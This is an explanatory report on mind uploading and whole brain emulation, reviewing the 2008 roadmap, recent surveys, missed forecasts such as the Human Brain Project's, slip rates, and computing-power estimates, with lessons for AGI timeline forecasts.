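# Why forecasts of mind uploading keep slipping and what that implies for AGI timelines

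## What brain emulation means and how its date is forecast

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer. The route that researchers discuss most is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings. An upload would be an emulation accurate enough to keep one person's memories and character. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, but people have been publishing predicted dates for decades, and some of those dates have passed. The calculation behind many of them also underlies well-known forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The record on uploading may therefore hold lessons for AGI forecasts.

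### Neurons and their wiring

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) gives the usual simplified picture in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. A neuron adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold, then fires a pulse, or spike. The spike travels down a fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Depending on the synapse, it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

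A connectome is a complete map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, down to single synapses. It can be written as a large table in which the entry A_ij gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, sometimes with a plus or minus sign for their effect. To make one, a laboratory stains a dead brain with heavy metals, cuts it into very thin slices and photographs each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest connectome so far by number of neurons, that of a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000.

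The table counts synapses, but as Mineault points out, it lacks their exact strength and delay and the electrical properties of the neurons. Anyone who wants to run a brain on a computer has to get those numbers from another source.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that cause them. For example, a language model trained on forty years of a woman's diary might write new entries with her opinions and phrasing, and her friends might not be able to tell them from real ones. Nothing inside the model need correspond to anything in her brain. An emulation of her brain would write similar entries because it reproduced the neural activity that led her to write them. The two could respond differently to a situation the diary never covered, where the language model would have little information about her to use.

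The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the distinction into mathematics in a long technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by its state x, a rule f that updates the state from moment to moment given the inputs I, and a function g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

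A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

If applied strictly, even the test for simulation is one that no model of a brain could pass. Brains are probably chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the copy and the original are doing different things. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

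People don't always use these terms consistently. Maximilian Schons, a physician who led a recent survey of the field, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for general readers, he says they are not, because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. Under the definition used here, language models simulate human behaviour, and the diary model simulates the behaviour of one person.

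A program can also contain a real connectome and still fall short of emulation. In September 2026, people used the new fruit fly map to create virtual flies and posted videos of them playing the video game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations with available code and found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's maker had trained it on a single track, and it could not play others. Other projects trained a flexible control program on top of the wiring, which Mineault thought left the connectome "beside the point".

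### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and they called it a first draft. It remains the standard reference, largely because it broke a science-fiction idea into measurable parts. Its central hypothesis is that a builder could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. The builder would need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which each component changes from moment to moment. If those are right, the larger behaviour should follow.

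How small the components must be is a separate matter, and the roadmap sets out eleven levels of emulation, from coarse to fine. Level 1 represents a mind as high-level information processing, in the manner of classic AI programs, with no neurons at all. At level 11 the model tracks quantum interactions in and between molecules. Most of the discussion concerns three levels in between:

- Level 4, the spiking neural network, includes every neuron, its firing and the changing state of its synapses, but treats the neuron itself as a simple unit.
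- Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the electrical state of the cell membrane: ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages. Models at this level usually divide each neuron into many small compartments.
- Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of the cell's metabolism in each compartment.

Emulating the brain in finer detail takes more computing power because there are more things to track, while a coarser emulation requires more understanding, because the function of a whole brain region is much harder to write down than the physics of a molecule. An informal poll at the workshop settled roughly on levels 4 to 6. Two participants hoped that a coarser level would do, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements from levels 8 or 9. The roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name, so the poll is a thin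 basis for a choice on which every calculated date depends. The roadmap also says that finer levels might turn out to be necessary.

Choosing a level of detail for the emulation assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that above some size, a system's behaviour no longer depends on the finer detail, so a model can leave that detail out. For example, one can copy what a computer chip does by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents that carry them. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. In 2008 it was unknown whether brains have scale separation, and there was some reason to worry that they don't, since experimenters had shown that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack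 scale separation.

A second scale in the roadmap, also numbered, concerns what the finished product can do.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects of a given size in the brain, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
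| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |

Criteria 1 and 2 are milestones that do not count as emulation. The roadmap lists three more criteria beyond criterion 5: filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. It mostly leaves these aside as poorly understood. Mind uploading, as used here, requires meeting at least criterion 5, which is far beyond a complete scan or even a model that convincingly reproduces falling asleep.

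### The 2025 report

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) succeeded the roadmap seventeen years later. It reassesses the field across five species: a worm, the zebrafish larva, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It organises the assessment around three capabilities.

Recording, the first capability, means measuring the activity of neurons in a living animal, either with implanted electrodes or by giving the neurons a protein that glows when they are active. Mapping, the second, means tracing how the neurons are connected, which requires the animal to be dead. Modelling, the third, combines the recordings and the map on a computer. Each digital neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how fast the cell recovers after a spike. The map shows which formulas feed into which, and modellers use the recordings to tune the numbers until the digital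 neurons behave like the real ones.

The 2008 roadmap also called for three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. Recording from living brains was not among them. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could infer a neuron's behavior from images of its structure, but listed how much a scan would reveal about that behavior as an open question. By 2025 recording had become a main requirement, which makes the task look larger than it did in 2008.

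Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a threshold for calling something a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without shape;
- run at the timescale of neuronal spikes.

The definition of "approximately all" has changed slightly. An earlier version, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), counts a model as whole-brain if it includes 90% of the neurons, while the later edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

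In the roadmap's terms this is close to level 4, the coarsest level the workshop favoured. The list also omits plasticity, the lasting change in connections through which brains learn. A fly model that cannot learn could therefore count as a minimal brain emulation, but it would not meet the roadmap's criterion 4. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's lay companion to the report, uses a stricter working definition, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which requires the growth and pruning of connections, neurons divided into compartments, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body. Anyone who announces or forecasts "the first brain emulation" could mean either kind, and the two might arrive many years apart.

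### Where requirement meets supply

To put a date on all this, forecasters usually begin with computing power, because it has grown so regularly. They estimate how much computing the task requires and how much a given budget buys today, extend the growth of the supply into the future, and read off the year in which it reaches the requirement. As a formula:

years to wait = D × log10(R / S)

R is the computing required, S is the computing the budget buys now, and D is the number of years the supply takes to grow tenfold. If R is 1,000 times S and D is five, the supply must grow tenfold three times, so the date is fifteen years away.

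If the forecaster has set the requirement ten times too low, the date moves by only five years. Sandberg and Bostrom say much the same of their own estimates and conclude that exact numbers are unnecessary. That holds for an error of one order of magnitude, but their estimates of the processing power needed at levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of ten million, which is thirty-five years at the toy rate of growth. The date also depends on the growth rate. If a tenfold gain takes eight years instead of five, the wait in the toy case rises from fifteen years to twenty-four. A budget a hundred times larger takes ten years off the original fifteen.

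Compute-based forecasts of AGI have the same structure. The best known is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI, rather than to run a brain model. She based her guesses on several biological quantities, called anchors. Since nobody knows the right figure, she spread probability over a range of requirements, so the forecast gives a probability for each year rather than a single date.

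Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". That term is defined by AI's effects on the world, whereas AGI is defined by ability. Definitions of AGI also vary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which is close to the sense used here. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not truly general. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had the advantage of being a well-defined goal, while AI had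 no clear measure of how far it was from success.

In both fields, the calculation estimates when the necessary resources will be available, not when the goal will be achieved. The roadmap describes its dates as the earliest at which the resources would exist at a given level and price. Even those dates depend on the requirement being right, because a method that needed fewer resources would bring them forward. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's method as a way to set bounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Rose Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that participants in a forecasting tournament gave later overall forecasts for transformative AI than Cotra's model produced from their own inputs. They may have expected obstacles besides a lack of resources, or simply distrusted the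 model.

The worm *C. elegans* shows how wide the gap can be. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Schons estimates that a single computer chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, so by the arithmetic above, an emulation of the worm was due about forty years ago. There is still no convincing digital worm because, according to Schons, nobody has the data to set the neurons' parameters correctly.

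## Published dates for uploading and what happened by them

Published dates for brain emulation are of several kinds, and it helps to sort them before scoring them. Some are promises by people who meant to do the work themselves. Some are resource dates, the years by which computers or scanners should be good enough for the job. Other forecasters spread probability over many years, and a few people gave only an opinion. A promise can fail for lack of money, which is little evidence about whether a forecast based on computing trends is right.

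### Promises and resource dates

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the best-known promise. In a 2009 TED talk, he described a supercomputer simulation of the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It* (2015). In January 2013 the European Union awarded his plan about €1 billion over another ten years, which put the new deadline in 2023.

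The Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011. Its plan had four steps: by 2020, a robot body that a person controls by thought; by 2025, a machine body that houses a transplanted human brain; by 2035, an artificial brain that receives a person's mind; and by 2045, a hologram body. The 2035 step is mind uploading as this report uses the term.

David Dalrymple made a much smaller promise, about the worm *C. elegans*. In 2011 he was starting a project at MIT to emulate the worm by stimulating its neurons one by one and recording the effects, and he expected to finish in two to three years. The LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021) recounts that, when pressed for numbers, he put 76% on a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014 and 99.8% on one by January 2020. Although he gave probabilities,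 Dalrymple was predicting the success of his own project. He left it in 2012 and later said that $1 million of seed money would have kept it going longer.

Forecasts of when the resources for uploading will exist are more modest. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their 2008 roadmap that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the electrical detail of each neuron (level 5) is enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was bolder in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expecting effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely from reverse-engineering the brain. He thought the computing power, memory and scanning needed for uploading would exist by the early 2030s. Allowing some years for refinement, he called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for successful uploading.

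The first of Kurzweil's dates is hard to score. By the mid-2020s, software could do a great deal of human intellectual work, much as he had predicted. But he expected it to come from copying the workings of brain regions, and companies instead built it by training large networks on text and other data.

In 2026, Schons estimated costs as well as dates. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, within three to eight years, given an investment of around $100 million. If that works, a first convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and he would add ten years to the error bars for the mouse and twenty to fifty for the human, which could push the human date to nearly the end of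 the century. He doubts AI will help as much as people expect, because many of the slow steps involve handling brain tissue and are limited by the speed of chemical processes.

Even the late-2040s date is for a first human emulation that Schons expects to be a generic brain without anyone's memories, not an uploaded mind. Schons expects builders to pool data from many individuals because no single one will yield enough.

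A forecast of when computers will be fast enough for emulation can differ greatly from a forecast of emulation itself, as two posts by the software engineer Jeff Kaufman show. In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, jefftk (2011) noted that a level 5 emulation would need computers about a million times faster than the best then available. That is twenty doublings, which would take until 2041 if speed doubled every eighteen months. Yet in the same post he guessed that human emulation might take 250 years, because work on the worm was going so slowly. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, jefftk (2014) thought the prospects had become substantially worse, since growth in computing had slowed too.

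### Probabilities and opinions

Several groups have given a range of arrival dates with a probability for each. Sandberg's 2014 model, for example, produces its range by randomly combining many uncertain delays.

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is an open question on a website where members of the public make forecasts. By October 2025, 173 people had answered it. Their median was November 2073, but the range ran 165 years, from January 2042 to 2207, so the median alone leaves out most of what the forecasters believe. Forecasters are much surer that AI will come first. On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance at 1%.

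Neuroscientists gave later dates. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in 2024. Part of the questionnaire asked when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human, and it set a demanding standard: the emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from that of the animal or person it copied. The median answers were:

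| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The figures for humans are less exact than they look because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years, which jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Someone who thought 2105 was the most likely date had to round it by at least ten years. Response rates were also low, at about 7% of the conference attendees and 12% of the memory specialists whose addresses worked.

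Two other surveys from 2025 are relevant to uploading but don't give a date for it. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when a computer would first have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Most of that probability is for ordinary AI systems, so 2050 shouldn't be read as a date for uploading. The experts gave a median probability of 15% that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation and 50% that it would be a machine-learning system, even though they thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of experience at all.

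McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of later revival. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or before. About two-thirds expected it to be the first revival method. They did not have to say when emulation would arrive, but they did date a rival goal, the freezing and full recovery of a living person. Most thought that goal would reach even odds between 2070 and 2100 or sooner.

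The remaining dates are opinions. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) sketched four scenarios in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* and thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds, which gives a date of about 2063. A neuroscientist whose 2025 article appears in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* would be "shocked" if uploading worked within a hundred years, but thinks it might within two hundred.

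The nearest date that has not yet passed is October 2028, and it comes from a second-hand report. In *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, Clark (2025) told a mailing list that brain uploading becomes an existing technology that month in a well-known AI forecast. In that forecast, AI causes the major technological changes of the next few years, so the uploading date depends on the predictions about AI being right.

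The table below lists promises first, then resource dates, then probabilities and opinions.

| Who | Published | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | Simulation of a whole human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| Human Brain Project | 2013 | The same, with EU money | 2023 | Missed; the goals changed |
| 2045 Initiative | 2011 | Robot body under a person's mental control | 2020 | Missed as a full body; brain implants can move robotic arms |
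| 2045 Initiative | 2011 | Human brain living in a machine body | 2025 | Missed |
| 2045 Initiative | 2011 | A person's mind in an artificial brain | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system, 76% likely | June 2014 | Missed |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | The same, 99.8% likely | January 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Software models of human intelligence, largely from brain reverse-engineering | Mid-2020s | Capable software came by another route |
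| Kurzweil | 2005 | Successful uploading | End of the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | Copying a living person's memories and personality | Early 2040s | Not yet due |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Human emulation possible, if level 5 is enough | Before 2050 | Not yet due |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or young fish, if funded | 2029 to 2034 | Not yet due |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse, if the smaller brain works | 2030s | Not yet due |
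| Schons | 2026 | Generic human brain, on the same condition | Late 2040s | Not yet due |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation | A spread of dates | Still open |
| Metaculus | 2025 reading | Full human emulation | 2073 (median) | Not yet due |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2025 | Human emulation | 2125 (median) | Not yet due |
| Caviola and Saad | 2025 | Any computer with subjective experience | 2050 (50% likely) | Not an uploading date |
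| McKenzie and colleagues | 2025 | Emulation able to revive people preserved by 2025 | None | Nothing to score yet |
| Kaufman | 2011 | Worm simulation | About 2021 | Missed |
| Kaufman | 2011 | No human upload this century | 2100 | Holding so far |
| Eth and colleagues | 2013 | Human emulation, in the likeliest scenario | About 2063 | Not yet due |
| Neuroscientist on Slashdot | 2025 | No working upload for a century | 2125 | Holding so far |
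| AI forecast, via Clark | 2025 | Uploading exists | October 2028 | Not yet due |

Eight of these dates have passed without the forecast coming true as stated. Six of the eight were promises, and the other two were Kaufman's guess about the worm and Kurzweil's forecast about mid-2020s models. The eight dates were for a simulated human brain, a simulated worm, machine bodies and software, not for uploading a person, so they don't show that uploading itself keeps missing its dates.

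This doesn't show that the careful forecasters are accurate. People who promise uploading tend to choose near dates, since few funders would back a project due to finish in 2073, and those dates arrive first. The dates from Metaculus, the roadmap and the neuroscientists could all be wrong, and nobody will know for decades.

The next real test is probably Schons's 2034 date for a fly or fish, and much work remains before then. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* (2025), no experiment had yet recorded nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to distinguish individual neurons and spikes.

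### Measuring how fast a date recedes

Complaints that a technology is "always twenty years away" can be made precise with a slip rate. Suppose a forecaster publishes a date D1 in year P1 and a revised date D2 in year P2. Then:

slip rate = (D2 − D1) / (P2 − P1)

A rate of 0 means the forecaster has kept the original date. At a rate of 1, the date moves a year later for every year that passes, so the event always stays the same number of years away. A negative rate means the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

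If the slip rate stays constant at s and the latest forecast puts the event N years away, the real wait is N / (1 − s). An event forecast to be ten years away takes twenty years to arrive at a slip rate of 0.5, and fifty at 0.8. Real forecasters don't revise this steadily, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how quickly modest slippage adds up.

Few people in the table have given two dates for the same goal. The clearest example of someone who has is Markram. The target date for his plan was 2019 when he spoke in 2009 and 2023 when the EU award came in 2013, so it moved four years in four years, a slip rate of exactly 1.

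Kurzweil's dates have barely moved. His 2005 book predicted uploading by the end of the 2030s. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects tiny machines to copy the contents of a living person's brain in the early 2040s. The date slipped two to four years over nineteen years, a slip rate between 0.1 and 0.2. This figure is rough because the two events are similar but not identical. A low slip rate also doesn't prove accuracy, because a forecaster can keep it low by ignoring new evidence.

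Forecasts can also move earlier. Schons writes that he found the idea of brain emulation absurd in 2023, but by 2026 he thought his readers might live to see a human brain running on a computer. He gave no date in 2023, so we can't calculate how quickly his forecast moved earlier.

When a forecast date passes and the forecaster never names another, we can still calculate a minimum rate of slippage by treating "not before today" as the new forecast. By the end of 2026, Markram's 2009 promise has slipped by at least seven years in seventeen, a rate of 0.4. The minimum is 0.3 for Kaufman's worm and 0.8 for Dalrymple's June 2014 date. These minimums approach 1 the longer the forecasts go unfulfilled, so the differences between them mostly reflect how far ahead the original dates were set.

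The slip rate is meaningful only when the same source forecasts the same event more than once. From Markram's 2009 talk to the Metaculus median of 2025, the date recedes by 54 years in sixteen, a slip rate of more than 3. From the neuroscientists' 2024 answers to Schons's 2026 essay, it moves more than seventy years closer in two. Nothing that happened in a laboratory in those two years explains the change. The neuroscientists gave the date by which they saw even odds of a copy that behaves just like the original, whereas Schons gave an optimistic date for a generic brain, on the condition that someone pays for it.

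Dates for simpler goals have the same problem. Researchers estimate that a wiring map of the mouse brain will take another ten to fifteen years, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. Schons thinks the newest methods could produce one with about five years and $100 million. Schons and the other researchers could agree about the technology and still disagree about whether anyone will fund the work.

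### The Human Brain Project

Markram had strong credentials when he made his promise. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two connected living neurons at once, which helped show how synapses strengthen and weaken. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne to simulate a cortical column, a small cylinder of a rat's cortex, on an IBM supercomputer. He also had a personal reason, because his son had autism. He told the *Guardian* that he wanted to step inside a simulation of the boy's brain and see the world as his son did.

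The money for Markram's simulation of a human brain came from a European Commission competition. In 2009 the Commission began planning "flagship" projects of at least €1 billion each, partly to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. Scientific American reports that a jury of 25 experts, whose names the Commission kept secret, picked two winners from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist. The other winner, a project to commercialise graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, ran without much controversy. It sought uses for an existing material, whereas Markram's project depended on facts about the brain that nobody knew.

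The goal had begun to change before the project was funded. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, traces the shift to the final stage of the competition, when Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier revised the plan to give computing technology a larger role. In the project's first phase, the official deliverables became computing infrastructure and tools for exploring brain data. Frégnac thinks his fellow neuroscientists lost trust in the project partly because what had excited them about it was disappearing.

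In July 2014, more than 800 scientists signed an open letter attacking the project's science and management and threatening a boycott. One trigger was the removal of a section on cognitive neuroscience from the core programme. Markram started a mediation process, and all but two of the 27 scientists on its committee sided with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the funds, and that some of the money had gone to projects run by Markram and other board members. Markram also sat on every advisory board, so he was in effect advising himself. He lost his place in the executive leadership, the cognitive section was restored, and the new management required every group to reapply for funding every two years.

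The scientific objection was harder to answer. Critics argued that copying the brain in such detail would explain nothing about thought or memory, much as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. They also doubted the copy would be accurate. Markram's team published a very detailed model of a piece of rat cortex in 2015, and it produced waves of activity like those in living brains. Frégnac points out that much simpler models produce similar waves, so the resemblance did little to show that the detail was correct. Most of the data behind the model came from slices of rodent brain at room temperature, with no behaviour to check the model against.

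The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain. It had spent about €600 million by *Nature*'s count, less than planned. It left behind mostly infrastructure: a detailed atlas of the human brain, two experimental computers with brain-like circuitry, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and models. A respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey named EBRAINS as an example of a project that failed to meet its ambitious goals.

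The project's defenders have a reasonable case. Even in 2015, some of its sharpest critics supported the work on tools and data, including Peter Dayan of University College London and Zachary Mainen, who helped to organise the open letter. The project's researchers also built virtual brains of individual people with epilepsy from their scans, to help surgeons find where the seizures start, and began a clinical trial of the method in France. These models became useful without the neuron-by-neuron simulation Markram had described. They are far coarser, treating whole patches of brain as single units.

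Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models and software. The largest detailed model Blue Brain had published covered part of a rat's cortex and had about 4.2 million neurons, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. By a narrow reading, this fulfilled Markram's promise five years late. According to Schons, the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The team had no real wiring diagram, so it extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. The team also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Few people would call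 the result the brain that Markram promised, but it suggests that he could have simulated 86 billion neurons and still lacked the information to connect them properly.

### Whether incentives bend the dates

Christoph Ebell, who became the Human Brain Project's executive director, thought its funding had encouraged exaggeration. He described meetings where someone would ask for a more exciting version of the proposal. "Then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists," he told Scientific American. The Commission had a large budget to justify, and Markram had a vision that politicians could announce. Frégnac calls this an economy of promises and suspects the ten-year horizon was part of the appeal because it created urgency.

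Such incentives probably do more to explain why officials accepted the date than where it came from, because Markram was already saying "within 10 years" in public in 2009, when the Commission was only starting to design its competition. Dalrymple explained the worm dates more simply, describing himself as a disciple of Kurzweil who was "prone to putting ridiculously near-future dates on major breakthroughs".

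Nobody has tested the effect of incentives on a large set of uploading forecasts, but Armstrong and Sotala (2012) did so for AI forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and classified each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

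They used the data to test two popular jokes about forecasters. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, the researchers compared the predicted arrival of AI with an estimate of when the forecaster would die. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%). Fear of death may still affect predictions, but not in this simple way.

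The other joke is that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years off, near enough to matter and far enough away that nobody will check before the forecaster retires. This one did better:

| Forecasters | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence, and two-thirds of the experts chose some other distance. The similarity between experts and non-experts is more informative. If experts chose this distance to protect their careers, journalists and novelists should show the pattern less, but they showed it slightly more. The researchers suspected that both groups were using the same mental shortcuts. They also found fifteen predictions that had already failed, and these had a similar spread of distances. That comparison is limited because forecasts for the distant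 future cannot have failed yet.

There are too few uploading forecasts to repeat the test. Two fit the pattern. The 2045 Initiative's mind transfer was at most 24 years away when Itskov announced it, and Schons's human emulation is a little over twenty years away. Three others do not. The date Kurzweil gave in 2005 was more than thirty years away, the Metaculus median was 48 years away, and the neuroscientists' median was about a century away.

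The surveys also give a little evidence on whether people with a stake in uploading are more optimistic about it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who work in brain preservation are likely to be optimistic about it, partly for financial reasons. The practitioners they surveyed gave an average 62% chance that emulation will ever be able to revive someone already preserved. The neuroscientists gave a median 40% chance that an emulation with the original's memories could in theory be made from a well-preserved brain. The questions differ, but the practitioners gave the higher figure, as one would expect. This may be as much because optimists enter the field as because of what they earn there.

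The people running a survey can also have a stake in its results, but here that made no obvious difference. McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation and Kendziorra runs one, and both helped write the neuroscientist survey, which produced the latest median date in the table. Their invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which made it harder for enthusiasts to select themselves.

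Armstrong and Sotala put more weight on a lack of feedback than on motives. Experts judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and someone forecasting a machine that has never existed can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between insight and grind, their term for large but familiar work. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but they are much worse at predicting when someone will have a new insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

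They named brain emulation as one of the few routes to AI whose supporters had made a convincing case that only steady work remained. That view has had a quick test only in the worm. Researchers had its wiring diagram and more than enough computing power, but the dates Dalrymple and Kaufman gave in 2011 for emulating it passed without a working emulation.

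## The computing power forecast

Simulating a human brain takes far more computing power than simulating a worm's. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the world's fastest computer was about a thousand times too slow to run even a simple model of every human neuron. They gave exact dates for when computers would be fast enough and showed their calculations, so readers can now check both the calculations and whether the predictions came true.

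### From operations to years

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second. To find the speed needed for each level of emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things a model must track by the operations each one takes per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, which models the electrical state of each cell, they divided the brain into 10^15 compartments and allowed 1,000 operations for each, at 10,000 steps a second. Running this model at the speed of a living brain would therefore take 10^22 FLOP/s. For memory, they multiplied the number of stored items by the bytes each one occupies. They then worked out when $1 million would buy enough computing power and when it would buy enough memory.

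| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Processing (FLOP/s) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, groups of neurons | 50 | By 2008 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4, spiking neurons | 8,000 | 2019 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10,000 | 2019 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^6 | 2029 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8, protein complexes | 10^8 | 2038 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
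| 10, single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The supercomputer trend assumes a tenfold gain every 3.7 years. The other trend follows the price of ordinary commercial computers, with a tenfold gain every 6.4 years. If C is the required FLOP/s, two formulas reproduce the processing dates:

supercomputers: year = 2008 + 3.7 × log10(C / 10^15)

ordinary computers: year = 2023 + 6.4 × log10(C / 10^15)

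Level 4 requires three tenfold increases from 10^15. At 3.7 years per increase, starting in 2008, that takes until 2019. At 6.4 years per increase, starting in 2023, it takes until 2042. Level 5 requires seven tenfold increases, which gives 2033.9 and 2067.8. The other entries fit this calculation to within about a year.

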